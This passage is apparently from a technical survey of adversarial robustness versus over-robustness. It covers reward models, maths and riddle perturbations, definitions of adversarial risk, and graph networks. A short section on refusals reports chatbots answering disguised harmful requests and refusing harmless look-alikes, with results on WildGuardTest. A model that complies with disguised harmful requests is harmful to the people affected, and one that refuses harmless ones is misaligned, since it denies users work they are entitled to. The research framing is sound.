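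*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar failure in models that answer questions about a passage. A meaningful change to the text, such as a swapped name, leaves the model's answer unchanged. Models trained against this failure outperformed a conventional model by as much as 10.9% F1, a measure of word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

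### Reward models

Large language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the definitions of the two attacks don't apply directly. Reward models are closer to classifiers. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. It can be too sensitive, when a change of format alters the score of an equally good answer, or too invariant, when a factual error leaves the score unchanged.

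*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that trains reward models against both faults. A large language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model must give the better version a higher score. To teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither is now a good answer, so the reward model should score them equally, whatever their length or style.

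If Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{better/worse}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The published formula has an extra minus sign in the second sum, which would reward unequal scores for tied answers. With the sign corrected, a score difference of 2 in favour of the better answer gives a loss of 0.13. The same difference between tied answers gives a loss of 1.13, and equal scores give the minimum of 0.69.

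On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, Crome raised the average accuracy of a model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.22% to 87.84%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.54%. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 meaning-preserving changes in reWordBench, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. It was less accurate than RRM in some cases, such as on difficult chat questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, where the difference was 3 points.

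Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version on quality-changing edits alone, without the tied pairs. It did worse on both benchmarks than every version trained with tied pairs. Crome, like BAT but unlike SAFER, improved on both measures compared with ordinary training. But RewardBench mostly compares separately written answers, and a reward model can rank those well and still miss a small factual error in an otherwise good answer.

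### Refusals

A chatbot can fail in both ways. It may answer a harmful request that a user has disguised, or it may still refuse after someone changes a harmful request into a harmless one that looks similar. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would address both failures.

The closest evidence comes from Crome. Srivastava and colleagues had a chatbot write several answers to each request in WildGuardTest, a set of safety tests, and used a reward model to choose one. Harmful requests succeeded less often with Crome than with the other two reward models, and the gap grew with the number of answers to choose from, while the rate of refusals on harmless requests stayed similar. However, Crome's training pairs change the answer and not the request, so the experiment did not test training on matched requests.

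### Maths problems with a new solution

In maths problems, the label is the correct answer. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original method still works on the "simple" version but gives a new answer, while on the "hard" version it fails.

In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version puts the three in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. This meets the definition of an invariance attack because the model kept its answer when the correct answer changed.

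All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. Harder problems also lower scores for other reasons, so the drop overstates the failure. For all but three models, fewer than 10% of errors had the same final answer as the original problem. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models by hand, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. Showing a model the original problem and its solution fixed some errors but caused almost as many new ones.

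These scores are out of date. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer ones for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after a kind of adversarial training with text. One copy of the model writes misleading hints, and another tries to solve the problem despite them. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time without a hint and 30% with it, the hint writer's reward is the difference, 0.5. The solver earns its reward for giving the original answer, because the hint doesn't change the problem.

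| Model | Original | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 test) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025 test) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini (2025 test) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (2026 test) | not reported | 93.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-4B after training with hints (2026 test) | not reported | 97.4% | 79.1% |

A model's accuracy on the hard edits rose by 5.2 points, more than on the simple ones, after it was trained to keep its answer despite misleading hints. Such training might be expected to make a model miss real changes to a problem, but general improvement could explain the gain, because the model also gained 10.2 points on average across seven sets of unaltered problems. A hint is also easier to separate from the problem than a changed word inside it.

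### Riddles and impossible questions

Familiar riddles show the failure more clearly, because the altered versions are easier for people than the originals. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so the literal reading works. They made 30 such pairs and tested 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

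| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the original trick were still there. Memorisation seems to be part of the cause, since models that had memorised a riddle were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its altered version. The drop in accuracy varied between models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them detect the change.

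*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) shows both failures in language models solving probability puzzles. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised classic puzzles without changing their structure. Several models also still answered "switch" after the researchers altered a puzzle so that this famous answer became wrong.

A model that is stable under rewording may still miss a change of meaning. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, the strongest of which was o4-mini. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. But when an edit made a problem's premise impossible, all four tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing this out. They were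 much better at noticing missing information. Golsefid only compared existing models, so the results don't show whether making a model more stable causes it to miss impossible premises.

Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether training on altered riddles would help, and whether any benefit would extend to other problems. Such training needs many altered problems with reliable answers. *ReverseMath* (2026) generates them by swapping the answer with a number in the problem. For example, "How many pencils are in 3 boxes of 12?" has the answer 36. The reversed problem gives this total and asks for the number of boxes, which is 3. A language model writes the new problem and another checks that it has only one solution. This supplies label-changing examples for reinforcement learning without the human labelling that limited the experiments on digits.

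## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The trade-off is avoidable in principle. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle resists both kinds of attack, because it changes its answer exactly when the true label changes. But learning such a classifier from examples can take an impractical amount of data, and nobody has managed it for images.

Three claims about the trade-off are easy to confuse. The narrowest, which Tramèr and colleagues' misalignment argument supports, is that no fixed norm ball can protect against both attacks if some label-changing edit is smaller than a harmless one. A broader claim is that current training methods protect against one attack at the expense of the other. This often happens, although BAT made both antonym and synonym attacks on text less successful than ordinary training did. The broadest claim is that every possible method must trade one protection for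 the other. This doesn't follow from the other two claims, and a perfect classifier is a counterexample because it would resist both attacks. The limits of norm balls apply only to methods that require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere inside the ball.

If an oracle decides the true label from the input alone, identical inputs have the same true label. Some impossibility proofs that seem to support the broadest claim use the original labels instead. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack turn inputs from opposite classes into identical inputs, so no classifier can give both their original labels. But one of the attacks must have changed the true label, and a classifier that follows the oracle is right both times.

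### Counting errors against the true label

There is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from an inexact definition. They introduce a base classifier, g, which plays the role of the oracle. For vision tasks, g is human vision. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is then

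$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;g(x+\delta)=g(x)}\big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq g(x)\}\big)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum restricts the attacker to changes that keep the true label. The subtraction leaves out inputs that f already gets wrong, since these are ordinary errors. Training minimises R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R(f) is the ordinary error rate and λ weights the adversarial risk.

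Their main theorem assumes that g is Bayes optimal, which means that it picks the most probable label for every input. Then g minimises both terms of the sum, because it has the lowest possible error rate and an adversarial risk of zero. Every classifier that minimises the sum is therefore Bayes optimal too, whatever the value of λ, so giving robustness more weight can't make a less accurate classifier preferable.

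The theorem also covers the logistic loss, a smooth convex loss that is practical to minimise, if the probability of each label always differs from one half by at least some fixed amount. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) reports that, under the standard adversarial risk, every convex loss is an unreliable substitute for counting errors on some data distributions, although such failures are atypical.

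These results apply to an ideal learner, which knows the data distribution and can choose any function. They also assume that g is Bayes optimal. If it isn't, one classifier has the lowest error rate and another has the lowest adversarial risk, so the trade-off returns.

With the standard definition, Suggala and colleagues could rule out a trade-off only under a margin condition, which requires the Bayes optimal classifier to give the same answer everywhere within ε of almost every input. They illustrated this with 100,000 points in two squares 2 units apart. In one square, 70% of the points are positive, and in the other, 70% are negative, so the best possible error rate is 30%. Linear classifiers trained with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 1 reached that rate. With larger budgets, the error rate could exceed 30% if λ was large.

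Adversarial training is still necessary under a better definition. Suggala and colleagues describe data in which a few features determine the label and the rest are always zero. Ordinary training by gradient descent starts with small random weights on the zero features and never changes them, because those features don't affect the loss. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on the data, but an attacker who slightly changes the zero features can fool it on at least 95% of inputs.

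### A penalty for ignoring real changes

Suggala and colleagues' adversarial risk excludes edits that change the true label, so it doesn't penalize a classifier for ignoring them. Suppose the data contain only two inputs on a line, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at 10. The true label changes at 1, and the attacker can move an input by up to 2. A classifier that switches from negative to positive at 5 makes no errors on the original inputs and has no adversarial risk, because the attacker can't reach 5 from either input. But moving the first input from 0 to 1.5 makes its true label positive, while the classifier still labels it negative.

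This doesn't contradict the theorem. The classifier is Bayes optimal on the data, and no input at 1.5 ever occurs there.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, add the missing penalty. They call a classifier over-robust at an input if an invariance attack on that input succeeds, and define an over-robust risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{over}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x),\;f(x')=f(x)}\big(\mathbf{1}\{g(x')\neq f(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq f(x)\}\big)\Big]$$

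If the two inputs in the example are equally common, the classifier that switches at 5 has an over-robust risk of one half, because the attack works from 0 but not from 10. A classifier that switches at 1 has no ordinary, adversarial or over-robust risk.

Gosch and colleagues prove that minimising the sum of the three risks always gives a Bayes optimal classifier, again assuming that g is Bayes optimal. The sum has to include the ordinary risk because a classifier that is wrong on every input scores zero on the other two, which count only inputs it gets right before the attack.

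### Fitting the budget to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, still require a classifier's answer to stay constant within some distance of each input, but they let that distance vary from input to input. An earlier version, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, gives the full definitions, starting with the margin rate. The margin rate, Φ(r), is the probability that an input lies within r of a point where the ideal classifier gives a different answer.

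If Φ(r) is at most 1%, the most robust classifier at budget r has an error rate no more than one percentage point above the lowest possible. If the labels also contain no randomness, it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on at most 1% of inputs. But for some data sets, a slightly larger budget makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

A single budget can also be too small for part of the data. In one example, two inputs with opposite labels are 0.2 apart, and another such pair is 1.1 apart. The close pair limits a shared budget to 0.1, although the other two inputs could each have a budget of 0.55. Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose an adaptive robust loss:

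$$\ell(h,x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big\{h(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ B^{*}(x)\not\subseteq B^{h}(x)\big\}$$

B*(x) is the largest ball around x in which the ideal classifier gives the same answer everywhere, and Bʰ(x) is the corresponding ball for the classifier h. The loss is 1 if h is wrong at x or if its answer changes too close to x. This loss never penalizes the ideal classifier for changing its answer, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

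However, h isn't penalized for keeping the same label too far from x, because Bʰ(x) is allowed to be larger than B*(x). The ideal classifier may also disagree with people, because it gives inputs that never occur in the data the label of the nearest region where data do occur. In the example with inputs at 0 and 10, it would switch labels at 5, even if people saw the label change at 1.

To apply the idea to a real data set, Chowdhury and Urner give each training input a budget of half the distance to the nearest input with another label. They prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier still becomes accurate, given enough examples, when random points within each input's budget are added to the training data. The proof requires at least on the order of 3^d examples for inputs with d features, which for MNIST's 784 pixels is a number with 375 digits.

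The rule would not prevent invariance attacks on MNIST. When distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, both its balls and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Voronoi cells would include every label-changing edit within the usual budget of 0.3.

### How much data exact robustness requires

The exact-in-the-ball risk compares a classifier's prediction with the true label at every point in the ball, so it counts both kinds of attack. Gourdeau studied whether a learner can make this risk small using random labelled examples.

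One obstacle is that the data may not show which features determine the true label. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and the first two bits are equal in every string that occurs. The true label could be the first bit or the second, and no amount of data can show which. An attacker who flips one of these bits makes the two rules disagree. Any classifier then has an exact risk of at least one half under one of the rules. Ordinary learning does not have this problem because either rule labels all the data correctly.

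Gourdeau proved that this problem is general. If the data can have any distribution and the attacker can flip even one bit, a family of rules is learnable only if it contains a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. Montasser and others had earlier given learning guarantees for the constant-in-the-ball risk, which hold for every distribution on which some classifier has zero risk of this kind. Their learner can copy each training label to the whole surrounding ball, the same step that makes adversarial training vulnerable to invariance attacks.

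Even with evenly distributed data, the exact definition can require a huge number of examples. Gourdeau's main example is again the rule "positive if certain bits are all 1", known as a monotone conjunction. Suppose the attacker can flip 10 bits, and the true rule uses one of two separate groups of 20 bits. Each possible rule labels a random string positive with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. After 360,000 random examples, there is still an even chance that neither rule labels any of them positive.

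A learner that has seen only negative examples might label every string negative. This classifier is almost perfectly accurate, and no sensitivity attack on it can succeed. But in about 59% of random strings, at least 10 of the 20 relevant bits are already 1. An attacker can set the rest to 1, which makes the string positive while the classifier still labels it negative. The learner can't fix this by guessing the rule, because it has no evidence about which group of bits matters.

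Each extra bit in the attacker's budget allows a similar example with rules two bits longer, which takes about four times as much data. For a budget of 28 bits, 360,000 examples become 25 quadrillion. In general, Gourdeau proved that learning monotone conjunctions takes at least

$$2^{\kappa\rho}$$

examples, where ρ is the number of bits the attacker can flip and κ is any number below 2, provided ρ is large enough.

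A logarithmic budget makes the problem manageable. If the budget ρ is log₂ n for strings of n bits, the lower bound becomes n^κ, which is polynomial in n rather than exponential. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* had already shown that budgets growing faster than log n rule out efficient learning. Gourdeau also proved that a simple algorithm succeeds when the budget grows no faster than log n. It starts with a rule requiring every bit to be 1, then drops any bit that is 0 in a positive example.

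The learner succeeds for different reasons with short and long rules. If the true rule uses few bits, positive examples are common enough for the learner to identify the rule exactly. If the rule uses many bits, a random string usually has more zeros among those bits than the attacker can flip. The learner may then never find the exact rule, but the attacker can rarely exploit that.

This result requires a fairly smooth distribution, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The distribution in which the first two bits always match breaks this condition, because flipping one of them produces a string with probability zero.

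Asking for more labels doesn't always help. Gourdeau considered a learner that can request the true label of any point near a training example, much as Rauter and colleagues asked people to label altered digits. The number of examples or requests needed to learn conjunctions still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. With a stronger kind of request, the learner asks whether the classifier is right everywhere within some distance of a training example, and is shown a mistake if there is one. Robust learning then becomes possible for many families of rules, without any assumption about the distribution, if that distance equals the attacker's budget, but learning is impossible for a wide variety of them if the distance is even slightly smaller.

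All these results concern how hard it is to find the right rule. In each example, that rule has an exact risk of zero, so the results don't show that resisting one attack must weaken resistance to the other.

### Graph networks and a computable true label

Gosch and colleagues measured both failures on artificial data, where a program can compute the true label after any attack. They studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation database, using each node's features and links. The attacker adds or removes links. People can't easily inspect a large graph, so researchers usually limit the number of changed links and assume that the node's class stays the same.

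The artificial graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each belonging to one of two equally likely classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of a link if they share a class and a 0.15% chance if they don't. These values imitate Cora, a real citation data set, and give the average node about four links. Each node also has 21 numerical features, whose class averages are K standard deviations apart. When K is small, the features are weak evidence of a node's class.

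Gosch and colleagues know all these probabilities, so they can calculate a node's most probable class before and after an attack, which they treat as the true label. Each link to a class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose a node has three links to class A, one to class B and uninformative features. Ignoring the small effect of missing links, the odds are 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. After an attacker adds three links to class B, the odds are 4.2 to 1 in favour of B.

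The table shows how often the true label changed when Gosch and colleagues added links from a test node to nodes of the other class.

| Links added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| Two more than the node already has | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% |

Standard robustness tests would count a network as correct for keeping its old answer on all these nodes. To find out how much this inflates the results, Gosch and colleagues measure robustness in two ways. R(f) is the number of link changes a network withstands, and R(f, g) counts only changes made before the true label changes. They divide both by the node's number of links and average over the test nodes. The over-robust share is then

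$$1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

If a network's prediction stays the same through five changes to a node, but the true label changes at the fourth, only the first three changes were harmless. The other two make up the over-robust share for that node, which is 40%.

Every graph network tested was over-robust when the links mattered. For a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, the over-robust share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 under a deliberately weak attack. The attacker could change as many links as the node had, and linked the node to those in the other class with the most similar features. Because this attack is weak, the network often keeps its answer after the true label has changed. With Nettack, an attack designed to fool graph networks, the share was 11.4%.

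Adding label propagation to the GCN lowered the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9%. Label propagation repeatedly passes labels along links, so that each node's score combines its neighbours' scores with its own starting value. In the combined method, nodes from the training set start with their known labels and the others start with the graph network's predictions. Adding label propagation did not lower accuracy on unaltered graphs, and it often improved resistance to sensitivity attacks when the links mattered.

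A method can therefore reduce over-robustness without weakening protection against ordinary adversarial attacks. The improvement probably comes from giving the network more information rather than from a better training objective. At K = 0.5, the best possible classifier is 59.0% accurate using node features alone and 90.3% accurate when it also uses the links and known labels. An ordinary graph network doesn't use its neighbours' known labels when predicting, so it may respond wrongly to a new link.

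Evidence from real graphs is less direct because nobody can compute the true labels. On Cora-ML, a citation data set, the GCN's predictions for nodes with a single link typically stayed the same through more than ten link changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust. Label propagation greatly reduced the highest levels of stability while keeping similar accuracy.

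### Outputs that should change in a known way

In some tasks, an attacker can know how an edit affects the right answer without modeling the data or asking anyone. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "A or B" is satisfiable, but adding "not A" and "not B" makes it unsatisfiable.

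Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, study tasks with known symmetries. A task is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the right answer in a corresponding way. For example, rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms, and rotating a drone's camera image rotates the path that a model should predict from it. Their definition of robustness combines a transformation T with a small perturbation:

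$$\max_{T}\;\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\;T^{-1}f(Tx')\big)\le\delta$$

Here d measures the change in the input, D measures the change in the output, and T⁻¹ undoes the transformation. Suppose a model predicts that an object will move up the image. After the image is rotated 90° clockwise, the model should predict a move to the right, and undoing the rotation turns "right" back into "up". If the model still predicts "up" after the rotation, it doesn't meet the definition, because undoing the rotation gives "left". The definition therefore penalises a model whose prediction stays the same when the correct prediction changes.

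If a model's design guarantees the same symmetries as the task, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness, so Schuchardt and colleagues could reuse existing certification methods. To certify a model that predicts molecular forces, they combined its predictions for many randomly perturbed inputs. For changes in atomic positions of up to 2 femtometres (two millionths of a nanometre), the guaranteed limit on how much the predictions could change was, on average, between 2 and 13 times smaller than the model's average test error.

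This definition handles only the changes that the symmetry describes. It still requires a nearly constant output for the small perturbation from x to x′. Repainting a "3" as a "5" isn't a rotation or any other symmetry of digit recognition, so the definition would treat it as a perturbation to ignore. Schuchardt and colleagues note that even rotations can be misleading for digits, because a distance that ignores rotation can't distinguish a "6" from a "9".

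### When people are the oracle

The proofs that accuracy and robustness are compatible apply to images only if the true label is well defined for every altered image. This condition is easily met in Gosch and colleagues' model, where every possible graph has some probability of occurring. But MNIST may contain nothing like a "3" with faint strokes that turn it into a "5". A classifier can then be Bayes optimal on MNIST and still disagree with people about the altered image.

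The standard definition would be good enough for images if the margin condition held at the usual budgets. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that the condition fails on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes larger than 0.1, but they were unsure about smaller changes. Bartoldson and colleagues later found deceptive images that suggest it also fails at the usual budget, since such images would have probability zero if the condition held.

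Suggala and colleagues suggest replacing the base classifier with a strong "teacher" network when people can't label enough images. This would make their risk computable, but training would reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher still labels an image "frog" after an edit has turned the frog into a deer, the new risk counts the edit as harmless and penalises a network for changing its label to "deer".

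Letting a network abstain doesn't solve the problem either. *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (Merkli et al., 2022) trains models to be robust only where they are accurate, and has them abstain where they aren't robust. Combining such models raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.2% to 87.8% at a budget of 1/255, and clean accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. But an over-robust network gives a stable answer around an altered image, so it wouldn't abstain under this rule.

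People can label individual images, but answering Gourdeau's stronger request means searching the whole ball. For Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made digits, a person came close to this by searching for label-changing edits within the budget. Such a search can provide a counterexample for training. But finding none doesn't prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the ball, and Gourdeau's learning algorithms need that assurance.
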